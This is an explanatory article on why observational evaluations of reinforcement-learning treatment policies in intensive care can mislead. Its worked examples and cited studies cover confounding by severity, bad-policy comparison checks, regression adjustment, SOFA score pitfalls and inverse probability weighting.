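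Researchers guard against this by testing the policy on patients the algorithm has not seen, which works when the pattern in the training data arose by chance, for example because a few patients who received a treatment happened to live. The pattern in the example did not arise by chance, so it would reappear in new patients. Another 1,000 patients treated by the same physicians would again show about 16 and 34 per cent, and a million would give more precise estimates.

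A new hospital will also reproduce the pattern if its physicians read the same bedside signs, as their training and guidelines give them good reason to do. If they instead gave the drug to 60 per cent of the patients who look ill and 40 per cent of those who look well, the death rates would be 28 per cent among the treated and 22 per cent among the untreated. If they ignored the signs, both rates would be 25 per cent. An external test can therefore reveal hidden confounding when prescribing habits differ, but the AI Clinician study's success in 128 other hospitals may only mean that the habits were similar.

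*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) acknowledges that factors missing from its data could be confounders, and leaves the question to future work. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) treats hidden confounding and differences between populations as separate problems, and states that reliable learning may require solving both.

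Differences in severity can make a policy look beneficial even when severity is recorded. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a registry of patients from 20 South Korean hospitals to train policies to choose drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, with a reward based on the patient's later disability. For 35,744 patients with a year of follow-up, the learned policy's estimated advantage over the physicians was small but statistically clear, at 0.0133 on a scale where a clinically important difference is 0.167. Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information other than treatment, and rewarded the policy only for outcomes better than the prediction. The estimated advantage fell to approximately zero (−0.0004).

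In theory, subtracting the prediction should not have changed the estimate. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition at the start, so subtracting it lowers the value of both policies by the same amount. Since the estimate did change, the evaluation had probably failed to separate severity from treatment. The subtraction corrects only for recorded severity, and Rhee estimates that it may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect.

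In an early analysis, hospitals whose physicians agreed less with the policy appeared to have more to gain from it (a correlation of −0.495 across the 20 hospitals). This correlation also nearly disappeared with the adjusted reward (−0.026).

### Good care and the patients who took their placebo

Agreement may also be a marker of good care. A well-staffed unit may notice falling blood pressure sooner, give antibiotics earlier and adjust doses more often. If its doses are also closer to the policy's, its patients will have higher agreement and better survival, and the benefit of the nursing and antibiotics will look like a benefit of matching the policy.

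The best-known evidence that following a treatment plan can predict survival without causing it comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began in the 1960s. It randomly assigned men who had survived a heart attack to one of several drugs or a placebo. In 1980 its investigators compared men who had taken at least 80 per cent of their pills with men who had taken fewer. Curt Furberg gives the results in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (2009):

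| Deaths within five years | Took at least 80% of pills | Took fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate, a cholesterol drug | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

Men who reliably took a placebo did just as well as men who reliably took clofibrate, so the first row alone doesn't show that clofibrate saves the lives of men who take it. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial reduced the gap between men who reliably took the placebo and those who did not only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points.

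Other trials repeated the finding. In the Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study, about 5 per cent of the participants who reliably took their placebo died, against 22 per cent of those who did not. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites earlier research that linked reliable use of a placebo to fewer motor vehicle and workplace accidents, which no heart drug could explain. People who take their pills evidently differ in many ways from those who don't.

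For decades, teachers used the Coronary Drug Project to argue that no statistical adjustment could make such groups comparable. Murray and Hernán reanalysed the placebo group and identified causes for much of the gap (*Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, 2016). The original investigators had recorded a man as taking no pills whenever he missed a clinic visit, and men who had just missed a visit died at 1.8 times the rate of those who had attended. Some men therefore counted as "unreliable" because they were close to death, much as patients who die before hour six can count as "non-followers."

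Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's last known pill count, which reduced the unadjusted gap to 11.0 points. Adjusting for the men's health at the start reduced it to 7.0. Adjusting as well for changes during the trial, such as new heart failure, angina or use of diuretics, reduced it to 2.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0. Their second study, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), also used the timing of deaths. Its main estimate of the gap was 0.01 points, with an interval from −12.2 to 13.2, so it could not on its own rule out a gap as large as the original one.

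The placebo result applies only partly to concordance analysis. In both cases the groups formed after treatment began and without random assignment, and declining health could move someone from one group to the other. But the men in the trial decided for themselves whether to take their pills, while intensive care patients have little say over their vasopressor dose. Careful habits, which can explain why someone both takes a placebo and avoids accidents, therefore can't explain why a physician's dose agrees with a computer's. The nearest equivalents to those habits in intensive care are the severity of the illness and the quality of the unit.

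The men also knew what they were supposed to take, whereas the physicians in a concordance analysis never saw the policy's recommendation. Agreement therefore means only that a physician happened to make the same choice as the policy. This will happen most often with typical patients who respond as expected, and those patients may have a better outlook anyway.

Most importantly, a placebo cannot prevent death, so the whole placebo gap had to be bias, but fluids and vasopressors can affect survival, so part of a concordance gap could be a real effect of the dose. The trial shows that a difference of 13 percentage points can arise without any treatment effect. It also suggests that adjusting for detailed information about how patients change over time can remove much of the bias, provided that the records include what drove the change.

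### Measurements taken after the decision

A policy learned from badly aligned records may respond to events that happened after the physician acted, which the physician could not have known about. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 at 8:00. A physician starts a vasopressor at 8:30, and by 9:00 the pressure is 75, where it stays until noon. The average from 8:00 to noon is about 71. If the state and the action both come from that four-hour window, the physician appears to have started a vasopressor at a pressure of 71, which is not especially low.

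A second patient receives the same drug at the same time, but their blood pressure stays at 55. In the data, the two patients appear to have been in different states when the physician decided, although their blood pressure was the same. A policy that recommended a vasopressor at 71 and none at 55 would have withheld the drug from both patients at the bedside at 8:30, but in the data it would match the physician's choice only for the patient who improved. This would happen even if the drug had no effect and the first patient had recovered without it.

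The SOFA score can reveal the treatment even more directly, because its circulation component gives points for the vasopressor dose. If the state includes a SOFA score calculated from the same window as the action, the policy's input already contains information about the dose the physician chose, which makes agreement easier.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* included the SOFA score in the state, averaged or summed measurements over four-hour windows, and used the highest vasopressor dose in a four-hour window as the action. Such a design leaks information if the measurements and the dose come from the same window. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis papers, ten of which used only four-hour steps.

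Sun and Tang avoid the leak by taking the usual precaution of pairing each action with measurements from before its window. Shengpu Tang also wrote *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) with Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo. That paper is about how temporal misalignment affects reinforcement learning for sepsis, and *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites it.

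Shifting the windows keeps later measurements out of the state, but it can cause the reversal of cause and effect that Frost and colleagues found in insulin records. They report that the reversal was already common with one-hour windows and became more common with wider ones. Sun and Tang found that policies using one- and two-hour steps performed best overall in one of their two training setups, but they measured performance with statistical estimates from past records, which could contain some of the same distortions.

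Frost and colleagues also worked with 30 virtual diabetes patients in a simulator, so they could check such estimates against actual results. They trained insulin policies on the simulator's original, irregularly timed records and on versions divided into regular windows, then tested the policies on the virtual patients. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions had supplied the data. Evaluation on the windowed records had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, because it used the same distorted records as the training. The size of the error may differ in a hospital, since the simulated decision times were random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates.

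## Testing the plot with policies known to be bad

Severity, selection and survivorship can all produce a V-shaped curve, but that doesn't show that they produced a particular one. A simple check is to draw the same curve for a policy that cannot be good, such as one that picks doses at random. If that curve looks just as favourable, the learned policy's curve is no evidence that the policy works, because a curve supports a policy only if a good policy would be more likely than a worthless one to produce it.

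### The 2018 experiment

Gottesman and colleagues ran this check on their 19,275 sepsis patients. They sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states, learned a policy for fluids and vasopressors, and plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and given doses. Both plots were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality at a difference of zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* had presented the same shape a few months earlier as a sign that its policy might be valid.

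The team then added two clearly bad policies. One assigned every patient a random treatment, and the other never gave anyone fluids or vasopressors. Both produced the same U shape. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable, so a reader could not tell from the plot which policy was learned from thousands of patient records and which would leave septic shock untreated.

Gottesman and colleagues concluded that researchers should avoid such measures. Where statistical evaluation is too difficult, they recommended asking expert clinicians and checking the medical literature. Three of the co-authors, Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Anthony Celi and Aldo Faisal, also worked on the AI Clinician. The paper on that system, published later the same year, included dose-gap curves in its supporting evidence.

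### Why three different policies gave similar curves

The never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the dose gap equals the dose the patient received, and the policy's curve plots mortality against dose. Sicker patients get more of both drugs and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap.

The other two curves resemble this one because of how the researchers grouped the doses. The policies could recommend only no drug or one of four levels, the quartiles of the doses physicians had given. Most of those doses were small and a few were very large, so the middle of each of the lower three levels was close to zero on the plot's scale.

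The dose levels in the 2026 sepsis study by Tan and colleagues show the effect. For fluids given over four hours, the lowest level ends at 50 mL, the second at 213 mL and the third at 520 mL, while the highest has no upper limit. If a patient received 2,000 mL and the policy recommended no fluid, the gap is 2,000 mL. If the policy recommended the midpoint of the first, second or third level, the gap is about 1,975, 1,870 or 1,630 mL. All four recommendations put the patient far to the right on the plot, so the patient's position depends mostly on how much fluid the physician gave.

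Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) report similar results in *Position*, a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions. They measured how far several policies' vasopressor doses were from the physicians' doses, using a root-mean-square average, which gives large gaps extra weight. The gap was 0.32 for a policy that never gave the drug, 0.31 for a neural network trained to copy the physicians, and 0.30 for the closest learned policy. A random policy had a clearly larger gap, at 0.50.

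Gottesman and colleagues' explanation fully covers only one arm of the U. The other arm contains patients who received much less than the policy recommended. A never-treat policy can't produce that arm, because no patient can receive less than a zero dose. With these dose levels, a gap that large usually means the recommendation was from the top quarter, and Gottesman and colleagues exclude those cases from their explanation. A learned policy can produce this arm by recommending large doses for very sick patients, some of whom happened to receive less.

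Levels of equal width would spread the recommendations more evenly along the axis, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest combining them with a narrower range of doses. But nearly all the observations would then fall into the first few levels, leaving very few for the most severely ill patients. The change also would not adjust for severity, so mortality would still rise with the dose given.

### Two sedation policies with opposite results

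The sedation study by Romero-Hernández and Camara shows that not every policy looks good on such a measure, although the 2018 experiment might suggest otherwise. They used records of 47,144 intensive care stays by 30,087 adults to train two policies that recommend hourly doses of opioids, the sedative propofol and two other kinds of sedative. The policies had the same training data and network design but different objectives. The first was trained only to reduce reported pain. The second was also trained to prevent death up to 30 days after discharge, with death weighted ten times as heavily as pain.

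Training kept both policies close to the physicians' usual doses. In the 20% of stays held back for testing, closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. Only the correlations between agreement and mortality had opposite signs, at 0.119 for the pain-only policy and −0.316 for the other policy.

Romero-Hernández and Camara interpret this as a warning about training policies on short-term goals alone. They traced the divergence to patients with many other illnesses, as measured by the Elixhauser Comorbidity Index. The pain-only policy tended to follow the doses typical of these patients, while the second policy departed further from the physicians' doses as the index rose. Patients whose doses closely matched the second policy therefore tended to have fewer other illnesses, and would be expected to die less often on any sedative.

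Neither policy had access to diagnoses, but both used a summary of the patient's history from a network trained partly to predict death. They could therefore respond to signs that a patient was likely to die. The reported correlations are not adjusted for comorbidity, so they don't show whether agreement with the second policy was still associated with survival among equally ill patients.

The two policies differed most on opioids and propofol. As comorbidity rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and held back propofol, while the second policy cut opioids and continued propofol. The researchers examined each drug separately and found that propofol accounted for much of the second policy's link with lower mortality. Patients whose propofol doses were close to the second policy's recommendations died less often, while those whose doses were close to the pain-only policy's recommendations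 died more often.

Propofol itself may have helped. The paper cites earlier studies in which patients on balanced combinations of opioids and propofol did better than those sedated mainly with opioids, though these studies measured length of stay and time on a ventilator, not survival. But propofol lowers blood pressure, so physicians have reason to give less of it to unstable patients. Patients who received a steady dose may have been stable enough to tolerate it. In that case, a policy that recommended steady propofol would agree with the physicians mostly about patients who already had a good outlook.

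Just as confounding could make the other policy look protective, it could make the pain-only policy look dangerous, so the positive correlation doesn't show that treating pain alone would kill patients. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and acknowledge the limitation of confounding by indication, which occurs when the reasons for giving a drug also affect the outcome.

### Choosing a comparison policy

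A random policy is the easiest comparison to add, but often a weak one. Take the earlier hypothetical hospital, where 10 per cent of the 500 mild patients and 40 per cent of the 500 severe ones die whatever the dose. Suppose that physicians now choose between a low and a high dose, and give the low dose to 90 per cent of the mild patients and 40 per cent of the severe ones. Four policies would then give these results:

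| Policy | Mortality when the dose agreed | Mortality when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Either dose at random | 25% | 25% |
| Low dose for everyone | 19% | 36% |
| Usual care (low if mild, high if severe) | 22% | 34% |
| High dose for everyone | 36% | 19% |

None of these policies would change anyone's chance of survival. The random policy shows no difference because it matches half of the mild patients and half of the severe ones. A learned policy that scored 19 and 36 per cent would look far better than the random policy but only as good as giving everyone the low dose. Its advantage over the random policy would show only that its agreement with physicians depends on severity.

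For a more demanding test, the comparison policy has to agree with physicians more often about some kinds of patient than others, as the learned policy does. The low-dose rule meets this requirement because physicians give low doses mainly to mildly ill patients. The copy of usual care, which is also the obvious severity rule here, meets it because physicians in this hospital are more predictable when patients are mildly ill. If physicians were equally predictable in both groups, the copy would show no difference either, so one comparison policy may miss confounding that another reveals. The last row shows that a harmless policy can look dangerous.

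Low doses matter particularly for sepsis because learned policies can drift towards them. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) attribute this drift to states that mix patients with more and less severe illness, in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*.

Liu and colleagues compared their learned policy with the physicians' choices, a random policy and a minimal policy that gave no vasopressors and as little fluid as possible. For both drugs, the learned policy's recommendations were closest to the minimal policy's. But the learned policy recommended an average of 485 mL of fluid every four hours, and it chose the largest volumes for patients in septic shock more often than physicians did. A dose-gap curve for such a policy should still be compared with one for minimal treatment, because a random policy resembles the learned policy much less.

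#### When random policies are not neutral

Agreement with a random policy is unrelated to severity only if agreement means an exact match. If agreement is instead measured by the distance between the recommended and actual doses, it depends on the dose the patient received. Suppose a drug has five levels, from 0 to 4, and the policy picks each equally often. A patient on level 2 is on average 1.2 levels away from the recommendation, a patient on level 1 or 3 is 1.4 away, and a patient on level 0 or 4 is 2 away. Patients far from the random policy's recommendation therefore tend to be those who received either no drug or a high dose.

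In the 2026 sepsis study, Tan and colleagues used an average distance of this kind and included a random policy to check that their results did not reflect "generic action variability alone." They adjusted for several measures of how ill patients were at the start. In the Boston data, distance from the random policy had almost no association with death (coefficient −0.01). In the Amsterdam data, greater distance was associated with higher mortality (coefficient 0.24, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37), with the odds of death about 27 per cent higher for each standard deviation of distance. The smallest coefficient among the four learned policies was 0.31, not much higher than the random policy's.

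The paper calls the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent and takes this as support for the learned policies. The Amsterdam result does not fit that description well. In Amsterdam, 22 per cent of patients died, compared with 15 per cent in Boston, so perhaps more of the Amsterdam patients whose treatment was far from the random policy were on the highest doses. In Boston, patients whose treatment was further from the random policy came out of shock sooner, as expected if many were receiving little or no vasopressor.

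The study also repeated its reward learning after shuffling the patients' outcome scores, and the resulting rewards had almost no correlation with real outcomes. This test is useful for finding errors in the method, but it can't show whether severity or treatment produced the original result, because shuffling breaks the link between outcome and severity as well as any link between outcome and treatment.

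#### A copy of usual care that looked harmful

Few studies include stronger comparisons. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their vasopressin rule with simpler rules. In *DeepEN*, Tan and colleagues tested a random feeding policy, a rule based on nutrition guidelines, and a neural network trained to copy the physicians. After adjustment for SOFA score, age, gender and weight, greater distance from the learned policy was associated with higher mortality (coefficient 1.06, compared with 0.30 for the guideline rule).

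For the copy of usual care, the log-odds coefficient was −0.86, with an interval from −1.44 to −0.27. Patients whose feeding differed from the copy by an average of one dose level had about 58 per cent lower odds of death than those whose feeding matched it. Researchers who interpreted this as they usually interpret a dose-gap curve would conclude that usual care was harming patients and that almost any departure from it helped.

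That reading is implausible given the same paper's statistical estimates of mortality, which are 22.6 per cent under the copy and 22.8 per cent under the physicians. Similar rates are expected because the copy was trained to do what the physicians did. The negative coefficient more likely reflects which patients received unusual feeding. For example, physicians may have fed the sickest patients cautiously and predictably, and varied their approach more with patients who were recovering.

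*DeepEN*'s learned policy clearly did better than all three comparisons on this measure, which counts in its favour. But the copy of usual care shows that the measure can produce a strong association, even after adjustment, that is little evidence of the policy's quality. If the random policy had been the only comparison, its near-zero coefficient could have led readers to conclude that such associations arise only when a policy has learned something useful.

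### How much a failed or passed check means

If a bad policy produces an equally good curve, the curve is not evidence that the learned policy is good, and any case for that policy needs other evidence. The learned policy may still be good, because confounding may be large enough to hide a real difference between the two.

A passed check is harder to interpret than a failed one, because it rules out only explanations that also apply to the comparison policy. A learned policy tends to recommend whatever physicians gave the healthier-looking patients. That may be no drug in one recorded state and the drug in another, and a low-dose rule would agree with the learned policy only in the first. The learned policy could therefore beat the low-dose rule, and most other simple rules, even if the drug had no effect.

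The comparison policy of never giving vasopressors may also be better than it looks. It would be disastrous for some patients, but it is right at most time steps, when blood pressure is adequate without them. A learned policy that also recommends none at those steps will have much the same curve because both policies are correct there. Comparing the two only at steps where their recommendations differ would be more informative, although the physicians' reasons for choosing one dose over the other could still confound the result.

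Even so, the check takes little work and can also expose problems in other measures. Luo and colleagues recommend testing statistical estimates of a policy's value with random, no-drug and maximum-drug policies, and with a policy that copies the physicians. In one of their comparisons, where scores closer to zero are better, a standard estimator gave a random policy −3.84, while the physicians' actual results scored −4.39. They argue that an estimator that ranks such a policy above experienced clinicians may be unreliable, whatever score it gives the learned policy.

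## Adjusting for how sick the patients were

If sicker patients match a policy less often, the obvious remedy is to compare equally sick patients. In the first hypothetical hospital, doing so removed the whole difference in mortality between patients whose doses matched the policy and the rest.

### Strata and regressions

Stratification means dividing patients into bands of severity and comparing them within each band. The 2017 sepsis study and Xu and colleagues both used SOFA scores to define the bands. Xu and colleagues found a V-shaped curve in every band except the sickest.

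These bands are wide, with Xu's middle band running from a SOFA score of 6 to 14. In the Boston records that Tan and colleagues used for their 2026 sepsis study, each extra point was associated with about 16 per cent higher odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving), even after adjustment for age, lactate and other measures. At that rate, a patient who scores 14 has more than three times the odds of death of a patient who scores 6. Differences in severity within the band can therefore still produce a V.

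Narrower bands improve the adjustment until each band has too few patients. Dividing SOFA score, age, lactate and other illnesses into five levels each makes 625 groups. The 25,370 intensive care stays in that study would average about 41 stays and six deaths per group.

Regression replaces the groups with a formula. For death, researchers usually use logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × distance + β₂ × SOFA + β₃ × age + …

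In this formula, p is the probability of death and distance is the average difference over the stay between the patient's treatment and the policy's. The coefficient β₁ is the rise in the log-odds of death for each unit of distance among patients with the same SOFA score, age and other covariates. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the factor by which the odds change. But the formula assumes that a step from 2 to 3 on the SOFA scale adds as much to the log-odds as a step from 14 to 15. It also produces an estimate where the records contain no comparable patients.

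### The feeding study

In *DeepEN*, Tan and colleagues studied 11,378 tube-fed patients. Their unadjusted curves for calories, protein and water showed the lowest mortality where physicians' choices matched the policy's. They took this to mean that the policy "tends to agree with clinician practice in lower-risk regions," which also describes confounding by severity. To address this confounding, they adjusted for SOFA score, age, gender and weight.

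After adjustment, the coefficient for distance was 1.06 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.45), so patients whose feeding was one dose level further from the policy's had about 2.9 times the odds of death. For the random policy, the coefficient was −0.06 (−0.51 to 0.40). The table gives only adjusted coefficients, so it's unclear how much of the raw association the adjustment removed. The study also reports that greater distance was associated with less stable glucose, phosphate and sodium. The covariate figures for sodium are identical to those for mortality, which looks like a copying error.

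An effect of 1.06 would be very large. In the same regression, each SOFA point adds 0.18, so one level of distance adds about as much as six SOFA points. For calories, the middles of the second and third levels differ by about 7 kcal per kilogram of body weight per day. The paper notes that randomised trials of more and less aggressive feeding have had mixed results. Those trials did not tailor doses to each patient's changing condition, so a tailored policy might do better, but bias seems at least as likely to explain a coefficient this large.

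The adjustment could still leave a lot of bias. The policy uses 102 variables, including a comorbidity score, lactate and the vasopressor dose, but the regression includes only four, and agreement can vary with any of the others. The regression omits comorbidity, which separated the two sedation policies of Romero-Hernández and Camara.

A more specific problem is that physicians and nurses slow the feed when a patient vomits or the abdomen swells, and such patients may be sicker in other ways. None of the 102 variables directly records vomiting or swelling, and the gut is not one of the six organ systems in SOFA. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) report in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that the developers of the revised score had planned to add the gut but left it out because it did not predict well enough.

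### A policy learned from discharge summaries

In their 2026 sepsis study, Tan and colleagues adjusted their regressions for more variables: age, SOFA score, comorbidity, lactate, mechanical ventilation and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). They had a language model read each patient's discharge summary and score the course of the illness from 1 (a rapid death) to 5 (a good recovery). They trained a reward function to rank the stays in the same order as these scores, then trained a policy to maximise that reward. For comparison, they trained other policies with the same algorithm but different rewards.

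The table shows how outcomes in the Boston data changed with each standard deviation of distance from a policy.

| What the policy was rewarded for | Log-odds of death | Hours until shock resolved | Fluid given per four-hour step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course described in the discharge summary | +0.48 | +7.8 | +61 mL |
| Survival only | +0.50 | +5.1 | +18 mL |
| Organ-failure score, lactate and survival | +0.50 | +5.4 | +17 mL |
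| Early-warning score and survival | +0.31 | +6.5 | +32 mL |
| Nothing (random doses) | −0.01 | −4.2 | +15 mL |

A coefficient of 0.48 means about 62 per cent higher odds of death for each standard deviation of distance from the policy, and 0.50 means about 65 per cent. A standard deviation may be a different number of dose levels for each policy. The confidence intervals for the first three policies overlap almost entirely, so the analysis gives no reason to prefer any of them for survival. Perhaps all three would save the same number of lives, or they may recommend much the same treatment because they share their data and algorithm. The coefficients may also mostly reflect a patient characteristic that raises the distance from any sensible policy, such as an illness severe enough to need unusually intensive treatment. The regression cannot distinguish these possibilities.

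Distance from the random policy had almost no association with death, so that regression shows roughly how well the severity measures predict death on their own. The SOFA coefficient was 0.15 in that regression but 0.11 in the regressions for the first three policies, where the shock index coefficient was also lower. Distance from these three policies therefore carries some of the same information as the severity scores. If distance rises with the part of severity that the scores capture, it probably also rises with the part they miss. A real effect of dosing could lower the coefficients in the same way, if sicker patients received worse-chosen doses and died because of them.

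A policy that usually recommends little fluid will differ widely from the treatment of patients who receive a lot, whether or not the fluid helps them. This explains the fluid column more simply than the paper's interpretation, which is that the discharge-summary policy gets good results with less treatment. The result for shock is partly circular too. The study counts any patient on a vasopressor as still in shock, so when physicians continue the drug against the policy's advice, they increase both the disagreement and the recorded length of shock.

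Tan and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may remain, and describe their results as evidence of "clinical alignment rather than policy optimality."

### When the severity score is sometimes wrong

Epidemiologists distinguish two reasons why adjustment can fail. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* calls confounding "unmeasured" when it comes from a variable that nobody recorded or adjusted for, such as a swollen abdomen, and "residual" when it comes from a variable that researchers adjusted for but measured with error.

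Residual confounding can be surprisingly large. In the first hypothetical hospital, mortality was 10 per cent for mild cases and 40 per cent for severe ones, and agreement was 80 per cent for mild cases and 20 per cent for severe ones. Suppose the analyst has only a severity score that classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly.

| Recorded severity | Died with agreement | Died without agreement |
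|---|---|---|
| Low (400 mild, 100 severe) | 40 of 340 (12%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |
| High (100 mild, 400 severe) | 40 of 160 (25%) | 130 of 340 (38%) |

The true difference is zero, but the raw difference is 18 percentage points. Stratifying by the score, which is right for 80 per cent of patients, leaves 13 points in each row and so removes only about a quarter of the bias. If the score were right for 90 per cent of patients, about 8 points would remain, and at 95 per cent, about 5.

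The bias remains because each row still mixes mild and severe patients, and the mild ones are more likely to be in the agreement column. More data would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports the same problem in simulations, where error in a confounder can move the estimated effect of an exposure away from zero even when the exposure itself is measured perfectly.

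Real severity scores measure only roughly how sick a patient is. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues tested the revised SOFA score in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025). It rated a patient who died in intensive care as sicker than one who survived about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the original score. Some of the errors are due to chance, since no score could predict every death, but others occur because the score does not fully capture severity.

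### A severity score that includes the treatment

SOFA has a further problem when the treatment is a vasopressor, because the dose is part of the score. According to *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019), a patient whose mean arterial pressure is below 70 mmHg gets one point for heart and circulation. A patient on norepinephrine gets three points for a dose of up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and four for a higher dose.

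Suppose three identical patients have a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg. One physician waits, a second starts norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min, and a third starts it at 0.15. The patients then score one, three and four points on the cardiovascular component of SOFA, although they were equally sick when the physicians decided. Adjusting for SOFA therefore partly adjusts for the treatment under study.

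Adjusting for the total SOFA score can make a vasopressor look better than it is. A patient on norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min with a total score of 8 has four points from other organs. An untreated patient with low blood pressure and the same total has seven. The regression treats the two as equally sick, but the untreated patient probably has the worse outlook. *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* found that in Finnish intensive care units, high cardiovascular scores carried a lower risk of death than high scores for other organs.

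At high doses the bias can go the other way. Patients on 0.15 and on 1.5 both get four SOFA points, though the second is probably much closer to death. In *Outcome of patients with septic shock and high-dose vasopressor therapy*, patients whose average dose exceeded 0.75 had about six times the odds of dying in intensive care after adjustment for SOFA. The drug may have caused some of the excess risk, but physicians raise the dose mainly when blood pressure keeps falling. A policy that recommends moderate doses will differ most from physicians' choices for these patients, and adjusting for SOFA will not capture how sick they are.

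Other parts of the score respond to treatment too. Sedation lowers the coma score, dialysis lowers creatinine, and a transfusion raises the platelet count. The 2025 revision still depends on treatment, because it counts more vasopressors than the original and also counts mechanical support for the circulation.

A "baseline" severity score can already include the effects of treatment. Researchers usually take the worst value for each organ over 24 hours. If they use the first day in intensive care, the score can reflect six of the dosing decisions being evaluated, one for each four-hour period.

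### Severity that changes during the stay

Both studies by Tan and colleagues measure distance from the policy over many decisions but adjust for how sick patients were at the start. The records in *DeepEN* run for up to ten days. If physicians depart from the policy because a patient is already dying, the regression still compares that patient with others who arrived equally sick and recovered, so the disagreement looks harmful even if it had no effect on survival. The Finnish study notes this weakness of first-day scores and cites earlier research that found that change in SOFA over time was the most reliable predictor of death.

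Adding severity scores recorded after treatment to the regression can hide a real benefit. Suppose a drug given at hour zero prevents severe shock. Of 100 treated patients, 20 are in severe shock at hour four, compared with 60 of 100 untreated patients. Whether or not they were treated, 40 per cent of patients in severe shock at hour four die, as do 10 per cent of the others. Mortality is therefore 16 per cent with early treatment and 28 per cent without, so the drug saves 12 lives per 100 patients. But if the analyst compares patients with the same severity at hour four, the death rates are identical and the drug appears useless, because it works by preventing severe shock.

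The hour-four score is also a confounder, because physicians use it to choose the next dose and it predicts death. The estimate for the second dose is therefore biased unless the analysis adjusts for the score, but adjusting removes part of the first dose's effect. Adjusting can even make the first dose look harmful, because patients who are in severe shock despite early treatment may have a worse underlying illness than untreated patients in the same state. An ordinary regression with one coefficient for the whole stay can't handle such a score well, so researchers use weighting.

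### What a surviving association is worth

If an association remains after adjustment and the adjustment model is reasonable, recorded differences in age, SOFA score and so on do not explain all of it. The apparent advantage of Rhee's stroke policy, by contrast, disappeared after adjustment. The sepsis study's result is somewhat stronger than the feeding study's in this respect, because it also remained after adjustment for comorbidity and lactate.

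Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that such a confounder would need with both the exposure and death, beyond the measured covariates, to explain an association completely. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, it equals

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

About 15 per cent of patients in the sepsis study died, and at that level of risk a coefficient of 0.48 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.48 per standard deviation of distance. This gives an E-value of about 2.3. To explain away the association, an unmeasured sign of illness would need to be 2.3 times as common among patients one standard deviation further from the policy, and to multiply the risk of death by 2.3. A weak confounder could not do this alone, but several could combine, and intensive care also has strong confounders, as the vasopressor doses above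 SOFA's top category suggest.

An association that remains after adjustment can justify a trial, especially if the policy's doses are within the range physicians already use and experts disagree about the best treatment, as is the case with tube feeding. But the coefficient should not determine the trial's size, because a trial designed to detect a 2.9-fold difference in the odds of death would enrol far too few patients to detect a plausible effect of feeding.

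## Weighting for severity that changes hour by hour

Inverse probability weighting uses severity to estimate how likely each patient was to get the treatment they got, rather than to sort patients into groups. Patients who got an unlikely treatment then count several times, to represent similar patients who got the usual treatment.

### A two-step example

The hypothetical early drug in the last section reduced the share of patients in severe shock at hour four from 60 to 20 per cent, and so reduced mortality from 28 to 16 per cent. Suppose physicians give it at hour zero to a random half of 1,000 patients. At hour four they give a dose to 80 per cent of the patients in severe shock and 20 per cent of the others, but this later dose has no effect. An analyst wants to know how many patients would die if everyone got both doses, and how many would die if nobody got either.

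In the records, 160 patients got both doses and 40 of them died (25 per cent), while 220 got neither and 40 died (18 per cent). The drug looks harmful because the later dose went mostly to patients in severe shock. Comparing patients with the same severity at hour four makes the drug look useless, as before. Weighting gives the right answer:

| Treatment and state at hour four | Patients | Deaths | Chance of that treatment | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
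|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses, severe shock | 80 | 32 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 200 | 80 |
| Both doses, no severe shock | 80 | 8 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 800 | 80 |
| Neither dose, severe shock | 60 | 24 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 600 | 240 |
| Neither dose, no severe shock | 160 | 16 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 400 | 40 |

Each patient's weight is one divided by the probability of receiving the treatment that patient got. The analysis excludes the 620 patients who got a single dose, and weighting increases each remaining group to 1,000, as if every patient in the hospital had been treated that way. Weighted mortality is 160 in 1,000 with both doses and 280 in 1,000 with neither.

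The method works because the weights remove the link between severity at hour four and the later dose but keep the link between the first dose and severity at hour four. Because of the first dose's benefit, 20 per cent of patients with both doses are in severe shock in the weighted groups, against 60 per cent of those with neither.

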